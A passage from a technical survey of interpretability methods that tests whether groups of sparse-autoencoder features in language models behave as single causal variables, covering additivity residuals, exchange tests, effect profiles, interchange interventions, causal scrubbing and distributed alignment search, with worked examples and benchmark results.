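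Changing the dictionary can concentrate an effect that was spread over several features. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that learns a graph of broad and narrow features during training. When a narrow feature has absorbed content that belongs to broader ones, training moves that content back to them. They compared this autoencoder with a standard sparse autoencoder on 26 concepts, "begins with A" to "begins with Z", using a classifier to pick each dictionary's leading feature for each letter.

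Removing the leading feature had an average effect of 3.91 logits in the new dictionary and 3.23 in the standard one. For 20 of the 26 letters, exceeding the effect of one feature in the new dictionary required removing the two leading features in the standard one. Unrelated features and random directions of matched size had average effects of at most 0.14 logits, so the larger effects are specific to the letters.

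This supports the view that standard dictionaries sometimes split a causal variable, and that a group of two features can be a better unit than either one alone. The split seems mild on average, though, since the leading standard feature had 83% of the effect of its counterpart. The comparison doesn't show that the two standard features are interchangeable. The extra one might supply the concept only on certain words, as the "short" feature did for words beginning with S, or it might affect the output in another way that the letter test doesn't measure.

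### The SAE Additivity Residual

The number of possible subsets doubles with every member, so 16 features already give 65,536. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, sample these subsets at random and measure how well the features' single effects predict the results. On each prompt, they take the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and one token position. For each subset S, they keep the features in S and subtract the contributions of the other selected features from the model's activation vector h:

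h(S) = h − (sum of z(i)d(i) over the selected features i that are not in S).

Here z(i) is a feature's activation and d(i) is the direction it writes. The rest of h stays the same, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers then run the rest of the model and record a number g(S) that measures the behaviour under study.

The simplest model of the results gives each feature a fixed effect:

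prediction for S = θ(0) + (sum of θ(i) over the features i in S).

A pairwise model adds a term θ(i,j) for every pair in which both features are kept. With 16 features, the single-effects model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137. Ma and colleagues measure 384 subsets per prompt, fit the coefficients on 256 of them, and test the predictions on the remaining 128. The SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is the share of the variation that a model leaves unexplained:

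SAR(r) = (mean squared error of the best model with terms for up to r features) / (variance of g(S) across subsets).

If SAR(1) is 0.05, single effects explain 95% of the variation. The difference between SAR(1) and SAR(2) is the additional share that pairs explain.

If all four conditions in the four-row table are equally likely, the redundant system's outputs of 4, 4, 4 and 0 have a variance of 3. The best single-effects model predicts 5, 3, 3 and 1, so it is wrong by 1 every time, and SAR(1) is 1/3. The synergistic system's outputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 also give 1/3. The residual therefore measures the strength of the interactions but not their direction. The sign of the pairwise coefficient gives the direction, since the coefficient is −4 in the redundant system and 4 in the synergistic one.

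A low residual may reflect the selected part of the activation vector more than the features. To check this, Ma and colleagues rotate the 16 features' contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same sum. With three features, for example, one new contribution could be two-thirds of the second plus two-thirds of the third, minus one-third of the first. Removing all the new contributions has the same effect as removing all the features, but removing only some of them does not.

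Ma and colleagues made this comparison in three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours, including copying, subject–verb agreement and recalling facts. The learned features had a lower median residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the learned features and 0.120 for the rotated pieces. So the learned features are better units for predicting joint effects than arbitrary pieces of the same activity.

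The residual would be exactly zero if the rest of the model responded linearly to the removals. Ma and colleagues found that many residuals were small, but the median was nonzero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested. Adding pair effects to the single effects improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 main combinations, raising the average rank correlation with the measured ranking from 0.978 to 0.996. The correlation rose much more, from 0.587 to 0.779, when they combined steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Single effects can therefore predict subsets well on simple tasks but poorly on harder ones.

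The size of the intervention also affects additivity. When Ma and colleagues halved the contributions instead of removing them, the single-effects residual fell in eight of nine settings. Supernode experiments often use larger interventions, multiplying activations by −2 or more. Predictions from single removals may be less reliable at those strengths, so researchers who rely on additivity should check it at the strength they use.

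These results don't show whether hand-made groups act as single variables. Ma and colleagues choose features for their high activation, regardless of what the features represent. On the Dallas prompt, the 16 most active features at a token might represent a city, a part of speech and the position in the sentence. The effects of such unrelated features could easily be additive, since they may influence the answer by separate routes. The features also come from a single layer and position, whereas the "Texas" supernode spans six layers.

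A researcher could apply the method to a supernode by replacing the 16 most active features with the group's members. They should report more than the residual, because one strong independent member can hide an interaction between weaker ones. Suppose a third member adds 20 to the output of the redundant system in the four-row table. The variance rises from 3 to 103, and SAR(1) falls from 1/3 to about 0.01, although A and B are as redundant as before.

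### Exchanging activation at a fixed group value

Removing members changes both the group's value and the balance between its members, and either can change the output. A fixed-value exchange test separates the two by lowering one member and raising another so that the group's value stays the same. If the group acts as one variable, no later feature or output should change.

For a group value of the form c(1)x(1) + … + c(n)x(n), where x(j) is the activation of member j and c(j) its weight, the test would run as follows:

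1. Estimate the weights on one set of prompts by changing each member slightly and measuring a chosen later feature. Keep the weights fixed from then on.
2. On new prompts, lower member j by t/c(j) and raise member k by t/c(k), choosing t so that both activations stay within their usual range.
3. Measure the other later features and the output.
4. Repeat with both members moved in the same direction by the same amounts, which changes the group's value.
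5. Carry out both interventions on matched control pairs that don't belong to one group.

The same-direction change is the baseline for judging the exchange. If the exchange has almost no effect while the same-direction change has a large one, the two members are close to interchangeable. If neither has much effect, perhaps because the output has saturated or other components compensate for the change, the exchange is uninformative.

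In the three-member example from earlier, members *a*, *b* and *c* start at 1. Feature D reads them with weights 2, 1 and 1, which are also the weights used to compute the group value. A second feature, E, reads the members with weights in either the same proportions or different ones.

| Change | D | E with weights 4, 2, 2 | E with weights 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Exchange: *a* falls by 0.5, *b* rises by 1 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
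| Same direction: *a* rises by 0.5, *b* rises by 1 | 6 | 12 | 10.5 |

With weights of 4, 2 and 2, the exchange leaves E unchanged. With weights of 1, 3 and 3, it raises E by 2.5, which is 71% of the effect of the same-direction change. Reporting this ratio would be more informative than reporting only pass or fail, since members of a real group are unlikely to be perfectly interchangeable.

A failed exchange may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong summary function. If later features depend on the product of two activations, lowering one from 1 to 0.5 and raising the other from 1 to 1.5 keeps their sum the same but lowers the product to 0.75. Halving one and doubling the other would keep the product at 1. A researcher can try several summary functions, as long as they use new prompts to choose between them.

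In a group that spans several layers, lowering a layer-4 "Texas" feature may change the layer-20 one before the researcher adjusts it. The researcher therefore has to set both members to their planned values and check that the other members haven't changed. As with effect profiles, only effects on features after the last member give a fair test.

Self-repair can also make a group look like one causal variable when it isn't. Other components may cancel the effect of exchanging two members, even though those members do different things. Running the test once with the rest of the model running normally and once with likely backups frozen would help show whether this happened.

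The supernode experiments by Ameisen and colleagues and by Birardi and Paulo don't include this test, because they scale every member of a set by the same factor, which keeps the members' proportions the same. Ma and colleagues change the proportions by keeping or removing features, but they don't hold any group value fixed. Data like theirs could still provide a first approximation of the test. With 16 members, many subsets would have nearly the same weighted sum, and a researcher could compare those subsets' effects on later features without designing a new intervention.

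## Whether members have the same downstream effects

Exchanging activation between two members leaves the rest of the model unchanged only if both members affect later features in the same proportions. A researcher can check this by measuring how much each member affects each later feature and comparing the results, without having to run every exchange.

### Measuring and comparing profiles

On one prompt, the researcher lowers one member by a small amount while holding the other members at their original values. The researcher then records the change in each later feature or output (the readers) and divides that change by the amount lowered. Repeating this for every member gives a matrix with one row per member and one column per reader. The readers should come after the last member. Recording their inputs as well as their activations helps, because a reader that stays below its threshold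 shows no change in activation even if its input changes.

The table gives an invented example with four members. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two profiles. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For A and C, it is (4×1 + 2×8 + 4×4)/(6×9) = 0.67.

| Member | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Signs shared with A | Cosine similarity with A |
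|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 of 3 | −1.00 |

If the readers are linear, features that act as a single variable must have proportional profiles, so the cosine between any two is 1 or −1. Sign agreement is therefore misleading for both C and D. C's effects have the same signs as A's, but C acts mainly on reader 2. D's effects have the opposite signs, but D could join A and B in one variable with a negative weight. The three "Digital" features all have positive edges to the same later nodes, but one of them could still differ from the others as much as C differs from A.

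A third measure covers the whole group at once. The researcher finds the one direction whose multiples best fit all the rows, and calculates how much of the matrix's sum of squared entries the fit accounts for. This share equals the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. It is 100% for A, B and D, and 84% when C is included. Scaling every profile to length 1 first, so that each member counts equally, raises the share with C to 88%.

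These shares seem high for a group that includes C, since lowering A by 0.25 and raising C by 1 leaves reader 1 unchanged but raises reader 2 by 7.5 and reader 3 by 3. With only three readers, the best direction's share is always at least a third. Without scaling, a weak member also has little influence on the share. If C's effects were ten times smaller, the unscaled share would rise to 99%, even though C would still act mainly on reader 2.

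The cosine between two profiles can also depend on the units used for each reader. For example, dividing all of reader 2's values by ten raises the cosine between A and C from 0.67 to 0.85. Proportional profiles stay proportional in any units. Researchers can make readers comparable by dividing each reader's changes by its typical activation. They also need the same figures for matched control groups, since unrelated features may have fairly similar profiles.

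### Predicted and measured effects

The cheapest profiles come from the attribution graph. Dividing an edge by the source's activation gives the effect of one unit on the target's input, but only the direct effect. To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues calculate an influence score. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. If M is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are

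M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

They tested these scores on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and recording the activations of later features. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graph identifies which features strongly affect which others. But the influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used the absolute size of the measured effects. A member that excites a later feature and a member that inhibits it equally strongly would get the same score. Ranks also discard proportions, since effects of 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranks as effects of 1, 2 and 30. The correlation therefore doesn't show that profiles read from a graph have the right signs or directions.

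Another experiment by Ameisen and colleagues does test direction. They made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model that the graph describes, with attention patterns fixed in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the agreement declined from layer to layer after that. Errors in size grew faster than errors in direction, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect this is because the replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation factors.

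A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees. If profiles read from a graph had errors of that size, two members with identical predicted profiles could have real profiles up to 74 degrees apart. A and C in the table are only 48 degrees apart, so a difference like theirs might not show up in the graph. The problem is worse for groups that span many layers. A fair comparison of the "Texas" members has to use readers after layer 20, and those readers are many layers downstream of the layer-4 member, where predictions of its effects are least reliable.

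A researcher could instead compare members by their weights, which don't depend on the prompt. The virtual weight between two features measures how strongly the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads, and it excludes paths through attention heads. Because millions of features share the residual stream, many of these weights are interference between features that are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 features from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They caution that the sample could have missed the texts where those connections matter. Profiles built from raw weights may therefore differ in many entries that have no effect on ordinary text.

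To reduce the interference, they multiply each virtual weight V(i→j) by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

V(i→j) × mean(a(i)a(j)) / mean(a(j)),

where a(i) and a(j) are the activations of the source and the target. This made the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. But it can give a tiny virtual weight a high score, and it handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that suppresses another is seldom active with it. It also makes the adjusted weights unsuitable for comparing the members of a split concept. Two members with identical virtual weights get different adjusted profiles if they fire on different texts, since they are then active alongside different targets.

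### One feature's effects in different contexts

Even a carefully measured profile may hold for only one prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how stable a single feature's effects are across contexts. They used three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they replaced the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, once with the feature and once without it, then computed the difference in logits. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison. Removing the feature always moves the layer-12 activation along the same line, so any difference between contexts in the direction of the logit effects arises in later layers.

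Hoang and colleagues scaled each logit effect to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarities between all pairs of contexts. A high average means that the feature has one stable direction, but a low average is ambiguous because effects on the same line can have opposite signs. For example, if the effects in three contexts are u, u and −u, the average is −1/3. They therefore also measured the share of the effects that one, two or more directions capture, as in the group comparison above but across contexts instead of members.

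The study covered two kinds of feature. "Value-like" features carry stable facts. They came from a task about which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. They came from four tasks where the answer or its format depends on examples in the prompt. The table combines the results for the three types of SAE. The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task it was selected for.

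| Pattern of logit effects across contexts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One stable direction | 3 | 25 |
| Two opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 |
| Structure in a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern met the criteria | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Very few features in either group had a stable direction. Value-like features more often had effects confined to a few dimensions (14% to 36% of them, depending on the type of SAE). The value-like total excludes 8,750 selected features that had too few usable contexts. More than half of the remaining features fit no pattern, which shows only that they couldn't be classified with these criteria. The results come from one layer of one small model.

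Features without a stable logit effect can still be important together. In one of the pointer-like tasks, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the label that earlier examples had paired with them. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together, accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. None of the first nine had a single stable direction. So a large joint effect, even compared with matched controls, is poor evidence that the members share a fixed profile.

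The logits may also be the wrong place to look for a common effect. A copying feature should raise the logit for "apple" on one prompt and for "car" on another, but it might still have a stable effect on the components that do the copying. Hoang and colleagues measured only the logits, so their results can't rule this out.

Researchers therefore have to state a group's profile for each context and compare its members before any averaging. In this invented example, each pair of numbers gives a member's effects on two readers.

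| Group | Prompt | Effects of A | Effects of B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| X | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Y | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Y | 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 |

In both groups, the average profiles of A and B are proportional, but only group X's members have the same effects on each prompt. Group X can count as one variable even if its effects depend on the prompt, because the condition for a single variable compares different settings of the members on the same prompt. The members' relative weights should also stay roughly constant across prompts. If A were twice as strong as B on one prompt and half as strong on another, no single weighted sum would give the group's value on both.

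### Similar activations, different effects

Methods that group features by their descriptions, or by when they activate, assume that features with similar activations have similar effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why observing activations is not enough to establish this. Their simplest example has two coordinates that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. Both coordinates correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first does not affect it.

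A small extension shows how much the observations leave open. Let the activations of two members be x(1) and x(2), and let the output be

x(2) + c(x(1) − x(2)).

On natural text the two activations are equal, so the output is X whatever the value of c. Raising the first member by one unit changes the output by c, and raising the second by one unit changes it by 1 − c. The observed data therefore fit any value of c, including values that give the two members opposite effects. Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. If an intervention's average change lies outside the range of variation in the observed activations, those observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about how the model responds.

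The held-out prompts came in sets of at most eleven, so the activations in each set could vary in at most ten independent directions, far fewer than their number of dimensions. In the median case, nearly all of a steering intervention lay outside the observed variation. A larger sample would cover more directions, but it still would not separate members that always fire together.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the gap with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A method based on activations ranked one feature first for this task, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although it changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

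The wider comparison covered eleven tasks and four models. Guo and colleagues ablated single features and tested two ways of predicting whether the output would rise or fall. The gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to a small change in the model's activations, gave the right sign for 91% to 97% of the nonzero effects, depending on the model. A linear fit between the feature's activation and the output across prompts was right in 17% to 35% of cases. Some of the cases counted as wrong were predictions of zero rather than of the wrong sign, because the fit used only activations at the last token, where some features never fire.

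Gradients therefore let researchers estimate effect profiles with little compute, because one backward pass from a reader gives its sensitivity to every member on that prompt. But the estimates become unreliable for large interventions. When Guo and colleagues steered features by five times their maximum observed activation, the measured effect per unit differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the measured value in most cases. As with additivity, researchers should measure profiles at the intervention strength they plan to use.

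These experiments were about choosing features rather than grouping them, so they don't show how often features with similar activations have different effects. Features that fire on the same texts may well have more similar effect profiles than random pairs do. A researcher could test this by comparing pairs with similar activations to pairs matched only for layer and activation strength.

### Groups whose members change

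A group's members can also change from prompt to prompt. In the "during" test described earlier, no feature was active on all twelve prompts, so a "say 'during'" supernode would contain different features in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues note that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises across prompts.

A group of features can still be a single variable when most of them are inactive on any given prompt. Suppose a researcher draws up a fixed list of "during" features and defines the group's value as a weighted sum of their activations. If the group is a single variable, its downstream effects should depend on that value and not on which feature supplies it. The researcher could test this with a fixed-value exchange, switching off the active feature and activating another from the list so that the weighted sum stays the same.

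Alternatively, the group may be only a label for several variables. If a researcher chooses the members anew for each graph from the active features that promote "during", the selection guarantees that every version of the group will promote "during", but the members may differ in all their other effects. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that each feature may represent a different kind of context in which someone would say "during". One might also promote words about wars, and another words about school terms. The group would then act as one variable only in its effect on the logit of "during".

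The "during" experiment recorded only which features were active, so its results are consistent with members having either the same or different downstream effects. Treating the group as a single variable is reasonable only if the researcher fixes the list of features in advance and the features can replace one another. Even a failed replacement would need careful interpretation, because activating a feature on a prompt where it is normally inactive may create a combination of features that the model never produces on its own.

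### Consistency and specificity of circuits

Membership also often changes in whole circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

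Consistency is the average fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 100 units and four of them are in the task's circuit, its consistency is 4%. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit in turn. For each task, they took the accuracy loss from ablating its own circuit and subtracted the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means ablating a task's own circuit reduces its accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit does.

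The table gives the results for five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using two attribution methods.

| Unit | Median consistency | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits, and far less consistent than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. The feature circuits' specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neuron circuits in the same model. Few features therefore recur across most examples of a task, but those that do matter much more to that task than to others.

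Part of the inconsistency may come from how researchers find circuits. The two attribution methods often disagreed about the same task. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, their circuits shared only 23% of the units that appeared in either. One method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average. An unstable attribution score could make membership seem to change even when the model uses the same features.

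A group of features can be consistent across examples even when its individual features aren't. For instance, two examples might use different "Texas" features from the same group. But merging units raises consistency almost automatically. An MLP block is a very large group of neurons, and moving from neurons to whole blocks and attention heads raised consistency from about 4% to over 75% but removed most of the specificity.

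A useful feature group should raise consistency without lowering specificity. A researcher could merge the features in Li and Subramani's circuits into labelled groups, recalculate both measures, and repeat this with random groups of equal size from the same layers. If the labelled groups were more consistent than the random ones and just as specific, that would be evidence that different examples use different members of the same group. To find out whether the members do the same thing, the researcher would still need to compare their effect profiles.

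## Setting a group to the value it takes on another input

Two prompts can activate different members of a group and still give the group the same value. Researchers can test for this with an interchange intervention, which runs the model on one input, the base, while holding the group at the activations it has on another input, the source. A simple causal model predicts the answer this should produce. Because the copied activations come from the model itself, researchers don't have to choose a steering factor.

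### Copying a group's activations

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange interventions for any causal model with inputs and outputs. The definition covers both a neural network and a three-variable diagram, so a researcher can make the same swap in each and compare the results. For the question about state capitals, the diagram is

city → state → capital,

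with one lookup table from cities to states and another from states to capitals. Suppose the base is the prompt about Dallas and the source is the same prompt about Oakland. The test has four steps:

1. Run the language model on the source and record the activations of the group's members.
2. Run it on the base with the members held at those values, let the rest of the model respond, and note the answer.
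3. In the diagram, keep the city at Dallas, set the state to California, and read off the capital.
4. Check whether the language model also answers "Sacramento".

The "Texas" supernode is too narrow for this test, because Texas is only one value of the variable "state". The Texas features should be mostly inactive on the Oakland prompt, so copying their activations from it would amount to ablating them, and the diagram doesn't specify a capital for "not Texas". The group has to include the features for California and the other states. Lindsey and colleagues' Texas swap similarly suppressed one group and activated another, but at strengths they chose. Copying a whole "state" group suppresses the Texas features and activates the California ones at the strengths the model produces on the Oakland prompt.

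The researcher also has to decide which token positions in the two inputs correspond, since the city name may take one token in the base and two in the source.

Geiger and colleagues use the diagram to work out what each setting of the group means. Whatever activations the group has on the Oakland prompt count as "California". If the dictionary has no features for two of the states, though, the group may be completely inactive on prompts about either of them. That one setting would then stand for both states, and the diagram would not be a valid abstraction of the network under that grouping.

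Geiger and colleagues also explain why steering is weaker evidence about how a model reasons than copying a value from another input. Steering a part of the network that has the same value on every input may well change the answer. But the model can't be using that part to tell Texas from California, and copying its value from another input would change nothing.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

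Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the simple model give the same output:

accuracy = (pairs with matching outputs) / (all pairs tested).

The table works through four pairs, with invented answers from the language model.

| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Language model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | Sacramento | Yes |
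| Oakland | Savannah | Atlanta | Atlanta | Yes |
| Dallas | Houston | Austin | Austin | Yes |
| Chicago | Dallas | Austin | Springfield | No |

The accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. But the predicted answer for the third pair doesn't change, because Dallas and Houston are both in Texas. A group with no effect on the answer would also match the prediction on that pair and score 25%. Researchers therefore need to report this baseline along with the scores of matched controls. Geiger and colleagues point out that the measure is the ordinary accuracy when the base and source are always the same input.

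The swap may have failed on the last pair because the group lacks some of the features for Illinois, or because the model recalls "Springfield" directly from "Chicago" without using the state. The dictionary's reconstruction error, which the swap leaves unchanged, may also contain information about Illinois. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) drop pairs in which the model answers either original prompt wrongly, which rules out one further explanation.

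The choice of pairs also determines which variable the test can identify. Copying features that represent the city of Oakland would also produce "Sacramento", because later layers could still compute the state from the city. To distinguish city features from state features, a researcher can ask a question about Dallas itself, such as when it was founded. Swapping the city features should change that answer, but swapping the state features should not.

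Multiple-choice questions in *MIB* similarly separate the correct answer's position from its letter. Suppose the base has choices labelled A to D and the correct answer is the fourth, while the source has choices labelled W to Z and the correct answer is the second. The swap should produce B, the second letter in the base, if the group represents position, and X if it represents the letter. Suppressing the group could lower the score for D either way, so it would not distinguish the two.

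### Sources that share a value

High accuracy doesn't show that the model treats every representation of "Texas" alike. Geiger and colleagues prove that any abstraction of this kind combines three operations: leaving out some variables, merging others into groups, and merging settings of a group that count as the same value. Merging variables loses no information by itself. Merging values requires the stronger assumption that the group's activations on a Dallas prompt and on a Houston prompt have the same effect on the rest of the model.

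A researcher can test this claim by copying the group's value from prompts about several Texas cities, such as Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, into one Oakland prompt. Each copied value should produce "Austin" and have the same effects on later features.

A stricter, mixed-source version takes one member's activation from the Dallas input, another's from the Houston input and a third's from the San Antonio input. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows several sources, provided each supplies a different set of members. All three cities are in Texas, so the diagram still predicts "Austin".

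Copying parts of a group from different sources can reveal that the group contains several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a representation that perfectly matched a simple model of lexical entailment, with one variable for whether one word entails another. But the representation split into parts for the identities of the two words. Suppose two sources contain the word pairs "dog, animal" and "rose, flower". Both have the value "entails", so copying both parts from either source gives the right result. Copying "dog" from the first source and "flower" from the second gives a pair that is not an entailment, so the mixed swap would fail. The paper also reports a representation of whether two objects are equal that did not split into representations of the objects.

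However, a mixed swap can also fail when the members have identical effects. Suppose two "Texas" features have activations of 4 and 0 on Dallas, and 0 and 4 on Houston, and a later feature depends on their sum. Taking the first activation from Dallas and the second from Houston gives a sum of 8, while the opposite mixture gives 0, which removes Texas. Features produced by splitting may often behave like this, as the ones in the two-name task did. A researcher can avoid the problem by using only mixtures with roughly the same weighted sum as the original sources.

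Passing the test may also mean little if the members barely vary between Texas prompts, because every mixture is then almost the same setting.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies the same idea to a whole explanation of a network. Any hypothesis about how the network works implies that some activations can change without affecting its behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with their values on other inputs and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research used it to test explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns (induction) and how another model judges whether parentheses balance.

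Geiger and colleagues write out the algorithm, which works backwards from the output. For each component in the hypothesis, it draws a random input on which the component's supposed variable has the same value as on the base input. For connections the hypothesis leaves out, it draws any input at random. Since each component gets its own draw, members of one group usually receive activations from different inputs, as in a mixed-source swap.

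Replacing everything outside the hypothesis is a good way to find features missing from the group. If a researcher leaves out an important "Texas" feature, causal scrubbing will often set that feature to the value it takes on a prompt about another state, and performance should fall. Tests that change only the chosen members can miss such a feature.

But causal scrubbing only predicts that behaviour will stay the same. Geiger and colleagues note that it uses the simple model to choose inputs and never intervenes on that model. Adding features with no effect to a correct group would not lower its score. A mixed-source swap to another value is a complementary test, in which the researcher copies the members from Oakland, Fresno and San Diego prompts into a Dallas prompt and checks that the answer becomes "Sacramento".

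### Distributed alignment search

All these tests start from a group that someone has already chosen. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong correspondences may miss real causal structure. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns where the variable is. It searches the model's activation space for directions, which may involve many neurons at once, and swaps the activity along them.

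For a single direction *v* of length 1, the swap changes the base activation h(b) to

h(b) + (v·h(s) − v·h(b))v,

where h(s) is the source activation and v·h is the amount of activity along *v*. For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8), the base activation (1, 2) and the source activation (5, 0). The base has 2.2 units along *v* and the source has 3, so the swap adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.48, 2.64). The new activation has 3 units along *v*, like the source, and the activity at right angles to *v* is unchanged. Both neurons change, although neither takes its source value.

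To swap several directions at once, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after each swap match the simple model's predictions. The researcher has to set the number of directions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns this number during training.

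Setting a group of sparse features at one layer also changes the activation vector along a set of directions, but the dictionary learns these directions without labels for states or capitals. DAS trains its directions on the same measure that researchers use to judge them, so high accuracy is meaningful only on input pairs left out of training.

### How feature sets compare with neurons and learned subspaces

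Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with sets of neurons, sets of SAE features and sets of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For each of these three kinds of unit, they trained a mask to select the set with the highest accuracy on training pairs. They also tried copying the whole activation vector.

One of their tasks is similar to the capitals example. The variables are a city's continent, country and language, and each prompt asks about one of them. Half of the base prompts ask about the variable that the researchers swap, so the answer should change, while the other half ask about a different variable, so the answer should stay the same. A group that has no effect on the answer would therefore score about 50%. Copying the whole vector does badly because it changes all the variables at once.

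Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a later competition on the same benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team submitted two nonlinear extensions of DAS. The table gives the accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team submitted no result.

| Unit swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Position of multiple-choice answer | Carry in addition |
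|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |
| Principal components | 62% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 53% (57%) | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| SAE features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 55% (57%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Neurons | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 58% (64%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
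| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | 84% (89%) | 70% (79%) | 72% (79%) | – | 53% (65%) |
| DAS with an added MLP | 83% (89%) | 70% (78%) | 72% (79%) | 81% (94%) | – |

SAE features did worse in every column than neurons (here, the individual coordinates of the activation vector). For country and language, they scored only 57% even at their best layer, not far above the score of an inert group. The gap was less consistent in Gemma-2-2B. At the best layer, SAE features were one point ahead of neurons for continent and language, but nine points behind for country.

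These results are a warning about hand-made groups, which aren't selected to maximise the score as the SAE sets were. Evidently, a dictionary can have interpretable labels without dividing the activity into units that are convenient to swap. But the benchmark used public SAEs and tested features from only one layer and one token position at a time. A supernode of transcoder features can span several layers, so it might capture more of a variable than any of these sets.

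The addition task shows what results the test can give when the proposed variable may not exist. The simple model has a variable for whether to carry a one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, setting the carry to its source value, zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found chance-level accuracy in Gemma-2-2B and only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the language models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. The earlier attribution graph for 36 + 59 is some reason to take the first possibility seriously, since Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to combine a last-digit pathway with estimates of the sum's size. But Haiku is a different model and could add differently.

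The nonlinear methods improved the country score by 12 points on average but barely changed the carry score. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can learn a variable themselves instead of finding one in the model, and they call for more controls. The team used the added MLP only during training, which may limit this risk, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

### Groups whose value is a point on a curve

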